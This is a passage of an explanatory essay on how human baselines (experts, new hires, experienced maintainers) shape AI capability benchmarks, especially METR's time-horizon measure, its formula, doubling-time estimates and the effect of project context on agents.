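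A second task, scoring philosophical arguments, does include a human comparison, and models did worse than people. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 in September on LMCA, a collection of rated conceptual arguments that is probably the same test or a closely related one. This kind of test relies on experts for both the right answers and the human score. An AI system that noticed a flaw all the raters had missed would lose marks for pointing it out. There is little reason to think this explains the present gap, but it will become a more serious problem if models get better at philosophy than the raters.

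Faisal notes that the judgement tasks are few and that most of the human completion times in the new set of tasks are estimates. This makes it hard to say how far behind the models are or how fast they are catching up. The tests do explain how Opus 5.5 can beat the best of several experts on TasteVal and still be "far from substituting" for Anthropic's researchers. TasteVal gives the model a fixed problem and a clear score, whereas a research scientist has to find a problem worth working on and may not know for months whether it was a good choice.

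### How much experts differ and what they cost

Studies differ widely in whom they count as an expert. GDPval would accept an accountant with four years in the job and an otherwise good enough record, while TasteVal wanted people who had recently worked at the leading AI laboratories. People recruited for the same study can also vary widely. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data on how long people take to complete software tasks and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would shift METR's estimates for AI models by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

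The same work from the same model can rate slightly worse than "human" or clearly better, depending on the human chosen for comparison. Suppose a GDPval professional's work would beat an ordinary colleague's 70% of the time. Counting ties as wins, Opus 4.1 had a 47.6% win rate against the professionals, which gives odds of 0.476/0.524, or about 0.91. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate strength from head-to-head results, the odds multiply. Opus 4.1's odds against the colleague would therefore be 0.91 × 0.7/0.3, or about 2.1, which is a win rate of 68%. The 70% is only an assumption, so this result is illustrative.

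This is a good reason to distrust the word "expert" when it appears alone, but a weaker reason to give up expert baselines, because a study can report what its experts had done, how they were chosen, and the median result as well as the best. A reader who knows that the baseline was the best of three specialists after two days of paid reading can make a reasonable guess at how a more ordinary specialist would compare.

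Cost is harder to avoid. The average human attempt on TasteVal cost $9,123, mostly in salary, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the baseline cost about $219,000. Few university groups could afford that, and the cost helps explain why only two people attempted some tasks. But researchers pay for the baseline only once. Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with the same human attempts, at about $11,000 per model, and the average falls with each new model.

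Expert graders, by contrast, must read each new model's work. GDPval's graders took more than an hour per comparison, so the 1,980 comparisons for each model take roughly a year of full-time work. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore trained an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. They still recommend human grading and warn that AI models often favour their own answers. The automated grader is a version of GPT-5, so it is most likely to favour OpenAI's models.

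## The case for the new hire who knows the field but not the task

TasteVal's experts knew their field well, but they saw only a summary of their problem before they started. Skilled people are often in this position at work, such as when a freelance developer takes over a website somebody else built, or a statistician joins a drug company and opens its trial data for the first time. METR uses this kind of person as the reference human for its time horizons.

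Researchers have good practical reasons to choose an outsider. A codebase may have only two maintainers, both busy, but any competent engineer can be its new contractor, so researchers can recruit people for hundreds of unrelated tasks. An outsider can also start with the same information as the AI system, whereas a system that loses to a maintainer may be less capable or may just not know something that nobody wrote down. The comparison also matches a choice firms often face when they need a one-off piece of work, between an AI system and a freelancer.

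### Barnes's definition

Beth Barnes, METR's founder and a co-author of the time-horizon paper by Kwa and colleagues, defined the new hire in a thread on X in March 2025. She noted that the time people need for a task varies wildly with their expertise, context and experience with similar tasks. A time horizon therefore means little unless METR specifies whose time it uses.

Barnes's reference human is a new hire, contractor or consultant with no prior knowledge or experience of the particular task, codebase or research question. They have all the relevant background knowledge and are familiar with the core frameworks, tools and techniques.

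New hires, contractors and consultants are all professionals from outside the project. Employers expect a new hire to keep getting faster for months, while they pay a contractor for finished work, and a consultant may have a specialty that nobody on staff has. These differences hardly matter on a task of a few hours, because nobody has time to settle in.

The new-hire baseline excludes prior knowledge only of the specific task, codebase or research question. An engineer who has moved ten companies' databases to a new system still counts as a new hire at the eleventh company, and will probably finish the move well before an equally clever engineer who has never done one. Barnes lists experience with similar tasks among the things that affect how long people take, but her definition doesn't specify how much of it the new hire has.

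"All the relevant background knowledge" is a demanding requirement. One of METR's tasks is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular dynamics simulation that uses the oxDNA package. Someone who met the requirement would know some molecular dynamics as well as how to debug, and few freelance programmers know both. Kwa and colleagues report that some of their contractors failed tasks because they lacked the expertise. METR uses only successful attempts to calculate how long a task takes, so the people whose times are counted are probably closer to Barnes's definition than the recruits as a whole.

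The new hire must already know the tools, so a web developer who has to learn a version-control system before fixing a bug doesn't qualify. The measured time should include learning the project and doing the work, but not learning the field.

### Whether models resemble new hires

Barnes hoped that the time a new hire takes on a task would predict how well AI agents do on it. Models have probably memorised most of the relevant background information, but their training data won't cover most individual tasks or projects. If a task takes a person a long time because they have to work out how an unfamiliar project fits together, it should be hard for a model for the same reason.

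The contractors' times predict AI success fairly well. When Kwa and colleagues averaged success rates across models, the logarithm of the human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success between tasks. Maintainers' times might have predicted success just as well, so this is only weak evidence for choosing the new hire. A small experiment on METR's own software fixes provides more relevant evidence. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times implied, but worse than the maintainers' times implied.

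Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty for AI over part of the range. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, but let difficulty follow any rising curve. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a contractor half an hour is, on average, not much harder for an AI system than one that takes two minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed the flat part long ago, so this affects the history of the trend more than the current figures.

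How closely a model resembles a new hire also depends on the project. Training on public code has probably exposed a model to much of Django, a popular open-source web framework, and to years of discussion about its bugs. Barnes's new hire has read neither. But a company's private code is new to the model, at least until somebody gives it the documentation. METR keeps most of its task content private so that models aren't trained on it, which makes her argument stronger for METR's tests than for work on well-known open-source software.

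Models also know about more fields than any new hire does. If a task combines molecular biology with tax law, a model has read about both, but most new hires would have to study one of them first. That studying would add to a contractor's time on the task, which would make the task look harder for the model than it is.

### What a new hire can do in a week

Barnes also hoped people could easily picture what a new hire can do in ten minutes, four hours or a week. Most managers have given a newcomer a job and waited for the result. That familiarity is an advantage over a percentage score, which means little to somebody who hasn't seen the questions.

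METR's tasks give some idea of what these times mean in software. The oxDNA bug takes 9 minutes. Writing a Python script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, including working out the conversion rules from examples. One 8-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, by writing custom code for a graphics processor. Kwa and colleagues think a task has to take about an hour before it could be worth paying for as a project in its own right.

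It is hard to picture what a new hire does in ten minutes, because in a real job they might spend that time looking for the right folder. Even the first week often goes on meetings, reading and waiting for somebody to set up an account. METR's contractors avoid these delays because they get a working computer environment, a written brief and a clear definition of success. They are more like freelancers with an unusually good brief than new colleagues, so anyone who imagines a colleague's first week will underestimate a one-week time horizon.

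The term "new hire" also leaves seniority largely unspecified. Barnes's requirement for background knowledge rules out most graduates in their first job, but someone with either three or twenty years' experience could meet it. Readers may therefore imagine people who work at very different speeds, and they cannot tell how METR's contractors compare with the person they imagine without knowing whom METR recruits.

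Public discussion of the time horizon suggests it is less intuitive than Barnes hoped. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that people often misread METR's chart because its measures are complex. METR has to explain on its page that the time horizon is not the length of time an AI system can work alone. It also explains that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is one people can't easily split up, such as debugging a complicated system where each fix reveals another problem.

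### How METR times people

The original paper used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The contractors who made them are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. They have five years' experience on average, and the software engineers tend to have more. On most tasks, they work in the same computing environment as the AI agents and follow the same instructions. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It asks them to finish as quickly as they can and pays bonuses for success and speed.

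The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose three contractors finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, which is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically has about four attempts, some of which may fail, so one person's time can noticeably change the length. If the slowest contractor had taken four hours instead of two, the length would rise from 60 to 76 minutes.

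METR uses this procedure for HCAST, its largest set of tasks, but not for the other two sets:

| Task set | Tasks in the original paper | Who attempted them | How METR sets the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 97, from 1 minute to 30 hours | Contractors working quickly towards a target score | Geometric mean of successful times, or an estimate |
| RE-Bench | 7 machine learning research problems | Contractors with 8 hours to get the best score they could | 8 hours for every task |
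| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66, from 1 to 30 seconds | METR's own staff | Geometric mean of the times to answer correctly |

On RE-Bench, an AI agent succeeds if it matches the average score of the contractors who worked for 7 to 9 hours. METR converted this score baseline into a time. Some of those contractors must have scored below the average, so they would fail by the same standard.

The SWAA tasks are single steps in a programmer's work, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Staff answer them in a custom app that starts timing after the general instructions and stops as soon as they choose. METR's usual setup would add several seconds to each time, which is more than a two-second task itself takes. The measured times therefore exclude the general instructions on the shortest tasks but include them on the rest. AI success rates jump between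 the two sets, and this difference in timing may be part of the reason. It only matters for trends that go back to the earliest models, such as GPT-2, which has a time horizon of 2 seconds.

### Tasks that nobody timed

METR doesn't have a reliable human time for every task. In the original paper, researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks from evidence such as informal test runs and the times for similar tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced the next version of the task suite, with 228 tasks, in January 2026. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, the times for 29% of those tasks are expert estimates. The share is much higher among the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of them.

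An estimated time depends on the estimator's idea of a new hire, which may be wrong. Kwa and colleagues found signs of this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software. Its annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. METR's contractors took longer than these estimates on the easiest tasks, where the gap was widest. Time horizons based on the estimates doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks.

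Kwa and colleagues think the estimates help explain this difference. If the estimates for easy tasks are too short, weaker models' measured time horizons will be too short as well, and progress from weaker to stronger models will look too fast. The few hours of familiarity might also matter more on an easy task, where finding the right file can be most of the work.

### The time-horizon formula

METR turns the human times and the AI agent's results into a time horizon with the formula

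p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, and *p* is the agent's predicted chance of success on it. The agent's 50% time horizon is *h*, and *β* (beta) controls how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) converts any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *p* is σ(0), or one half, which is why *h* is called the 50% time horizon.

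To find *h* and *β*, METR runs the agent several times on each task (about eight in the original paper and six now), marks each run as a success or failure, and chooses the values that best fit the results. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones, so that a dozen crossword puzzles don't count as much as a dozen unrelated problems.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

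p/(1 − p) = (h/t)<sup>β</sup>.

Suppose an agent has a time horizon of 2 hours and a *β* of 0.86, using natural logarithms. On a task that takes a person 24 minutes, *h*/*t* is 5. Raising 5 to the power 0.86 gives odds of about 4 to 1, so the agent's chance of success is 80%. The chance is 50% on a 2-hour task, 20% on a 10-hour task and about 6% on a 50-hour task.

These numbers are fairly realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% time horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter than its 50% time horizon, and a *β* of 0.86 makes it 5 times shorter. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the agent's 99% time horizon would be only about 34 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% time horizons, because it would need many more tasks, all very short, to measure one accurately.

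An AI with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two agents with the same time horizon could therefore be good at quite different tasks.

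The formula depends only on the ratio of *h* to *t*, so if the contractors had been faster by the same factor on every task, every model's time horizon would shrink by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. When ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the time horizons changed much more.

An error that varies with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger contractors on its harder tasks. If it had, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical contractor, and the time horizons of the best models would be too low. Progress would then be faster than the chart suggests.

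### How far practice departs from the definition

METR's contractors fit Barnes's definition better on long tasks than on short ones, where reading instructions and submitting work took up to three quarters of their time. These steps have little to do with background knowledge or the difficulty of the problem. Barnes recognised that counting setup time makes a big difference on short tasks. METR mostly counts it, except on the SWAA tasks.

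Suppose this overhead takes 5 minutes on any task. A 10-minute task contains 5 minutes of work, and an 8-hour task contains 7 hours 55 minutes. An AI system whose time horizon grows from 10 minutes to 8 hours has improved 48-fold on METR's scale but 95-fold measured by the work alone. If the overhead varies from task to task, it also makes the short times noisier, which may help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found such a weak relationship in the range from 2 to 30 minutes.

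The recordings that METR reviewed also show contractors spending more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one port to another). Barnes's new hire should be familiar with such techniques, but the contractors may still have met her definition, because most engineers who know what port forwarding is have to look up the command. Real new hires look things up too, so a baseline time that excluded this would be unrealistic.

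METR says AI agents are faster than people partly because they need to look up fewer things. This difference weakens the resemblance between contractors and models. Two tasks may each take a contractor an hour, one because it requires hard thinking and the other because it requires looking up twenty half-forgotten commands. The second is probably much easier for a model.

METR's main page describes the person whose task times it reports both as a "human expert" and as someone like a new hire, while METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) refers simply to "human contractors". These descriptions are compatible. A cardiologist, for example, is still an expert on their first day at a new hospital.

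"Human expert" is still misleading on its own. Most people would take "a task that takes an expert two hours" to mean two hours for someone doing their usual job. METR thinks its task times are probably longer than that. Calling the baseline "an expert who is new to the project" would prevent the confusion.

### Current time horizons and doubling time

Time horizons grew from about 2 hours to about 12 in less than a year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the figure for Opus 4.6, and the others come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*:

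| Model | Release | 50% time horizon in hours | Confidence interval in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, after it had published the first three figures, so those figures aren't exactly comparable with the last. The interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide because METR had few tasks that the model couldn't do. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

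Errors in the human times may also make the strongest models look better than they are. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for noise in these times could lower the leading models' 50% time horizons by about 30% (from 12 hours to a little over 8, for example), though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty. METR had only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took more than 30 hours.

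METR's update of November 2026 added longer tasks to deal with this. According to the headline of Faisal's summary, AI can now finish a week's worth of human work, which would be about 40 hours. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a time horizon of 12 hours in February would reach nearly 70 hours by November. A week of work is somewhat less than that, but the range for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to allow for either. In January, Cotra had predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and given only a 20% chance to anything above 40.

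The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. In the original paper, it was about seven months for models released since 2019. With the tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, it was 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (about 2.9 months) for those released since 2024. The new figure of 3.6 months lies between these two. The previous set of tasks had given 165 days for models released since 2023, so revising the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

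Measuring human times is expensive, which helps explain why most of the times in the November set are estimates. Four attempts at each of 31 tasks that take 40 hours would require METR to pay for 4,960 hours of skilled work, nearly twice as much as in the whole original study. METR would also have to find people willing to spend a week on a task they might fail.

If these estimates are too long, the calculated doubling time is too short. Suppose a model's time horizon rises from 1 hour, which METR can measure with contractors, to 40 hours, which it has to estimate. At one doubling every 3.6 months, this takes about 19 months. If a new hire would actually finish the "40-hour" tasks in 20 hours, the time horizon has doubled only 4.3 times instead of 5.3, and the true doubling time is 4.4 months. Progress is therefore still very fast even if the estimates for the longest tasks are off by a factor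 of two. The error matters much more when judging whether a model can do a week's work or half a week's.

Longer tasks also change what the new-hire baseline measures. Someone new to a project who starts a 40-hour task on Monday will know a good deal about the project by Friday, so the time includes both learning the project and using that knowledge. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, about 167 hours, as a milestone partly because Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had used it in a definition of AGI, and partly because new hires begin to finish their training and become useful around then. They suggest that an AI system with a one-month time horizon could learn about a project as an employee does, and so take on tasks that depend on context. If time horizons are now about 40 hours and keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach one month in the summer of 2027.

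## The case for the experienced employee, and what knowing the project is worth

A firm considering an AI system for a job usually has someone doing that job already. That person knows the codebase or the clients, remembers why the last attempt at a change went wrong, and has a good idea of what the manager will send back. If the firm compares the system with a newcomer who needs all morning to find the right file, it will overestimate what it gains by switching.

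METR's reason for recruiting professionals also supports this baseline. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), METR researcher David Rein said that timing random people off the street wouldn't be very useful, because they don't do such tasks in the real world. METR wants baseliners who would naturally be expected to do the work. Outsiders don't normally fix bugs in a company's private code, so by that standard METR should time the maintainers. The blog post *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* likewise argues that predicting when AI will automate real coding requires tasks that depend on context and a comparison with people who have that context.

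The drawback is that each such baseline applies to only one employer. A maintainer who wrote the code and one who inherited it last year will take different times to fix the same bug, and neither time is much help in estimating how long the work would take at another firm. METR would struggle to chart AI progress from such numbers, but it does warn readers that an 8-hour time horizon doesn't mean an AI can do 8 hours of what a professional who knows the project does in their day-to-day job. The size of the gap depends on how much faster that professional is than a newcomer, which METR tested on its own code.

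### Real issues from METR's own repository

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requests for a fix or change) from an internal METR repository. Staff had resolved them in their normal work, and no model could have seen the solutions in training. One issue contained two unrelated requests, so the researchers split it, making six tasks. They recorded how long the maintainers took on the tasks and obtained contractors' times for four. They also had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) and o1 attempt every task at least five times.

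Maintainers graded the results as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before they go into the code. A change scored 1 if they could accept it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed minor corrections before they could accept it, and 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time and score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
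|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min, 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, part 1 | 235 min | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min, 1.0 (slightly different version) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min, 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. In Issue 1, a step that draws a graph crashed because it couldn't find where to save the image. Issue 8 was a one-sentence report that a statistical procedure left out a reweighting step. The contractor worked on it for nearly two hours and still produced something the maintainers would have sent back.

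Issue 11 was the easiest task for the maintainers, who needed less than five minutes to write simple comments in ten Python files. No model completed it in about 30 attempts. GPT-4o averaged 0.02 over 12 attempts, which means it scored 0.25 once and zero every other time. Writing a comment is easy for someone who knows what the file is for, and the contractor, who took 93 minutes, presumably spent most of that time learning that.

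Knowing the project also helped with grading. Different maintainers' scores for the same work had correlations of 88 to 91%, compared with 50 to 60% for contractors who tried grading. Maintainers were also faster, taking 3.5 minutes per submission while contractors took 8.

Even 3.5 minutes of review is a lot when the fix itself takes 5. A maintainer who reviews the AI's attempt, and writes the fix personally if the attempt is wrong, saves 1.5 minutes when the AI is right and loses 3.5 when it is wrong. The AI therefore has to be right 70% of the time for the maintainer to break even. This somewhat overstates the problem, because easy issues were quicker to grade than average and many firms would have a colleague review the maintainer's own fix anyway.

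### Why the contractors' times fitted better

METR's time-horizon formula can turn either set of human times into a prediction. On METR's usual tasks, GPT-4o had a time horizon of about 9 minutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29 minutes and o1 39 minutes. With a *β* of 0.86, the value in the earlier example, the formula gives these average success rates for the four issues that have both times:

| Model | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
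|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

Judging by the maintainers' times, all three models should have succeeded on most of these issues. Predictions based on the contractors' times are within about ten percentage points of each model's score. The scores include partial credit, so they aren't quite success rates, but the gap between the two sets of predictions is much too wide for that to matter.

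The likely reason is that the models, like the contractors, started with only the issue and the code. A maintainer who resolves an issue in five minutes had learned how the repository works months earlier. The contractors and models had to do some of that learning during the task.

Some of the good fit is probably luck, though. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors and models had difficulty for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques, asking questions like "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data and its processing steps) or "what is bootstrapping again?" The models had this knowledge but performed poorly with the larger codebase. In this repository, the two handicaps happened to have about the same effect. In a project that used only familiar tools, the contractors would work faster, but the models might not.

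METR saw people and models diverge more sharply in a test with a single task, finding a fact in a collection of documents. When METR replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and stopped naming the report that held the answer, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that phrase, found nothing because the real name was "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. Sensible file names are a small piece of written context, and here they helped people, while the instructions that went with them misled the model. This is only one task and an old model, but it is a reason not to assume that whatever slows down a newcomer slows down an AI equally.

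### How much of the gap is context

Four pairs of times is a very small sample, and three of the maintainer times are 5 minutes. If the one paired with the contractor's 81 minutes was really 3 or 7 minutes, the contractor was 27 or 12 times slower instead of 16. The lowest slowdown also comes from Issue 8, where the contractor didn't produce an acceptable fix. METR usually counts only successful attempts, which would exclude this time and leave slowdowns of 14 to about 19.

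The raw ratios, however, probably overstate the value of knowing this repository. Barnes's new hire already knows the core tools and techniques, so a contractor who has to look up DVC falls short of her definition. That contractor loses time for lack of background knowledge rather than context, and a better-matched one would have finished sooner. The maintainers may also be unusually good at this kind of work, since METR hired them to do it.

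The models were also early, so the zeros in the table don't show what AI can do with a repository today. If the formula still holds, a model with Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon should succeed about 85% of the time on a task that takes a contractor 93 minutes.

The gap may be better described by subtracting the maintainers' times from the contractors' than by dividing. Subtracting gives delays of 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes, which are much more alike than the ratios. It looks as if contractors needed roughly 80 extra minutes to get into the project, whatever the job. Four issues can't establish this, especially when three of them took the maintainers equally long, but the distinction matters a great deal for longer work. A maintainer's 8-hour job would take contractors 80 hours if they always need ten times as long, but 9 hours and 20 minutes if they always need an extra 80 minutes.

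### Easy and hard tasks on SWE-bench Verified

METR's timing check on SWE-bench Verified also suggests a gap that shrinks. The annotators had sorted the problems into broad time bands for an imaginary engineer with a few hours' experience of the codebase, who knows more than a contractor on the first morning but much less than a maintainer. METR had its own contractors attempt six of the problems:

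| Annotators' label | Time METR assigned to the label | Contractors' times | Contractors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 min | 8, 26, 67 and 84 min | 32.9 min |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 min | all between 2 and 3 hours | 131.6 min |

The contractors took more than eight times the assigned time on the easy problems. On the hard ones they took about 10% longer than assigned, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with only two problems.

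The eightfold figure may overstate the gap, because its 3.9-minute baseline comes from a label and not from timing an engineer. METR converted each label to the geometric mean of its two ends, which for 1 and 15 minutes is 3.9. An annotator who chose "under 15 minutes" may well have had 12 in mind. If all four problems would have taken the imaginary engineer 12 minutes, the contractors were less than three times slower. Three of the four problems still took the contractors longer than 15 minutes, and two of those overran by more than 50 minutes. Either the annotators underestimated the easy problems, or they were right that a few hours with the code makes such problems much quicker. The check can't distinguish between these explanations.

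### What a shrinking gap does to the doubling time

If one human baseline is faster than another by the same multiple at every task length, switching to it doesn't change the doubling time. But if the gap shrinks as tasks get longer, switching distorts the trend, because it shortens the time horizons of weak models much more than those of strong ones.

This distortion helps explain why time horizons doubled faster on SWE-bench Verified (every 70 days) than on METR's own tasks (every 143 days). Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1, the time horizon on METR's tasks rose from 8.6 minutes to 39 minutes, or 2.2 doublings. On SWE-bench Verified, using the annotators' times, it rose from 1.2 minutes to 51 minutes, or 5.4 doublings.

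The shortened labels account for only part of this. They explain the weakest models' results well. GPT-4's time horizon was 7.2 times longer on METR's tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude 3 Opus's was 7.8 times longer, close to the eightfold gap that METR found on the easy problems. But GPT-4o had a time horizon of 6 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. If a 6-minute label means about 40 minutes for a contractor, GPT-4o's time horizon on METR's tasks should have been about 40 minutes, but it was 9. Something else must have raised the later models' SWE-bench scores. Training is one possible cause, since SWE-bench takes its problems from well-known public projects such as Django.

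Still, suppose that lacking context adds a fixed 80 minutes to a newcomer's time on each task, and that contractors' times are the right guide to what a model can do. A model with a time horizon of 90 minutes on the new-hire baseline can then do about 10 minutes of an experienced employee's work. When its successor reaches 12 hours, it can do 10 hours and 40 minutes of the employee's work. The new-hire time horizon has doubled three times and the experienced-employee time horizon six times. AI systems would therefore start much further behind experienced staff than behind newcomers, but catch up about twice as fast.

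### Whether context matters on month-long work

Forecasters have disagreed about how to treat the gap on long tasks. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, an essay on what METR's results imply for AGI, applies a tenfold penalty for missing context when it estimates how long it will take for AI to be able to do work that takes people a month. A commenter on the essay objected that the measured ratio comes from jobs that take only a few minutes for someone with months of accumulated context. The commenter estimated that someone who had to acquire the context and then do a month's work would typically need two months in all, or perhaps six in a very tricky field, rather than the 5 to 18 months the ratio implies.

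The essay's author agreed that the difference between the two kinds of engineer should shrink as tasks get longer but wasn't sure about simply removing the penalty. One reason was that if even a one-hour task is too short for a contractor to learn much about the project, the benefits of learning may not show up in METR's human times until the tasks are much longer.

The commenter seems right about the direction, but a total of two to six months for a month's work is far more than a fixed delay of 80 minutes would produce, since 80 minutes is less than 1% of a 167-hour month. Bigger jobs touch more of the project, so there is more to learn before doing them well. Somebody writing comments in ten files needs to know what the files do, while somebody redesigning the statistics needs to know who uses the results, which earlier designs failed and what the organisation plans to do next year. Most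 likely, the delay grows with the job but more slowly than the job itself. However, the commenter's numbers are guesses from experience, and nobody in this exchange had timed people with and without context on a month-long task.

Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate that onboarding takes anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year. If they are right that a system with a one-month time horizon could learn a project as a new employee does, the system can remove the experienced employee's advantage by spending its first few weeks learning.

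METR's tasks barely test this kind of learning. New employees learn a lot by asking people, but METR points out that all of its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. None of the tasks involves a conversation with a human over several turns. A system could therefore reach a one-month time horizon on these tasks without having to discover that the written plan is out of date and only one colleague knows the new one. The system would also have to remember what it learned from one day to the next, or it would stay at the level of a new hire.

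### Giving AI systems what the staff know

In a comment on METR's paper, Samuel Albanie argues that AI systems won't need a month to catch up. He assumes that knowing a codebase and its surroundings is worth a factor of roughly ten, and thinks most of that comes from onboarding that staff finished long ago. AI agents can read far faster than people, but developers don't give them what an employee sees. He lists chat threads, emails, future plans, meeting notes, the machine's command history, and other issues in the repository. He calls this unused information a "context overhang", and expects agents that get it to gain at least most of what people gain from onboarding.

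He also argues that many long and valuable tasks depend on context, while METR drew its trend from tasks that don't. As models move on to longer tasks, the measured trend will therefore be too slow if those tasks are to represent real work. Albanie predicted that time horizons would rise sharply at first and then more smoothly, since each extra batch of documents should help less than the one before.

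Time horizons have since grown faster than METR's original trend. METR measured this growth mostly on self-contained tasks, where lacking access to emails and chat threads makes little difference, so it isn't evidence for his explanation.

His point about onboarding matters for the baseline itself, because an experienced employee's speed takes time to acquire. Suppose a maintainer spends four weeks, or 160 hours, learning a project and then saves 80 minutes on every issue. It takes 120 issues to make up the time spent learning, and the firm has to pay for that time again when the maintainer leaves and a replacement starts. A comparison between an AI system and the present staff leaves this out, which is reasonable for a firm deciding what to do this month but much less so for one planning its hiring for the next five years. If an AI agent could learn the same things in minutes, it would have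 the advantage on both counts.

Albanie may have underestimated how hard it is to find the right information. Sehgal (2026), in *Stratum*, reports that coding agents still start every session with no memory of their past work. Medium-sized projects already exceed the largest available context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so an agent can't read everything. It rarely needs to, because in 752 real bug fixes, the median fix changed two files, and those files and the ones they directly import made up less than 10% of the repository. But it is hard to know which files are relevant. Of the pairs of files that programmers changed together, 47% had no connection that an agent could trace through the code, even by following long chains of imports and links to tests. Sehgal concludes that agents have to learn such connections from the project's history. A maintainer knows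 them from having changed one file and broken the other.

Experiments with memory have had mixed results. Agents in *SWE Context Bench* (2026) solved significantly more problems, in less time and at lower cost, when they had accurate summaries of relevant past work. This supports Albanie, although summaries that are both accurate and relevant are hard to produce. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tested memory systems that had to organise a repository's history themselves. It linked 555 coding tasks to 4,869 earlier ones from the same repositories, about nine for each, and controlled how relevant the earlier tasks were. Memory made agents fail some tasks that they could otherwise solve, even when the history was related to the task, and unrelated history tended to cause more of these failures. They failed mainly because they reused what they remembered without checking whether it still applied.

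Long-serving employees make this mistake too, but a good one usually remembers why the team did something as well as what it did. The same study suggests that memory systems may lose the reasons. Agents that received the raw records of earlier attempts needed substantially fewer steps than those that used a memory system, and the researchers recommend that future systems preserve information about the process. However, a survey, *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), concludes that the quality of stored experience matters more than the quantity and that unfiltered records can spread old errors. Small reminders may have no effect. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) found no measurable difference when researchers reminded a small agent, built on Google's Gemma 4, of its last finding, but this is weak evidence about the leading models, which are far more capable.

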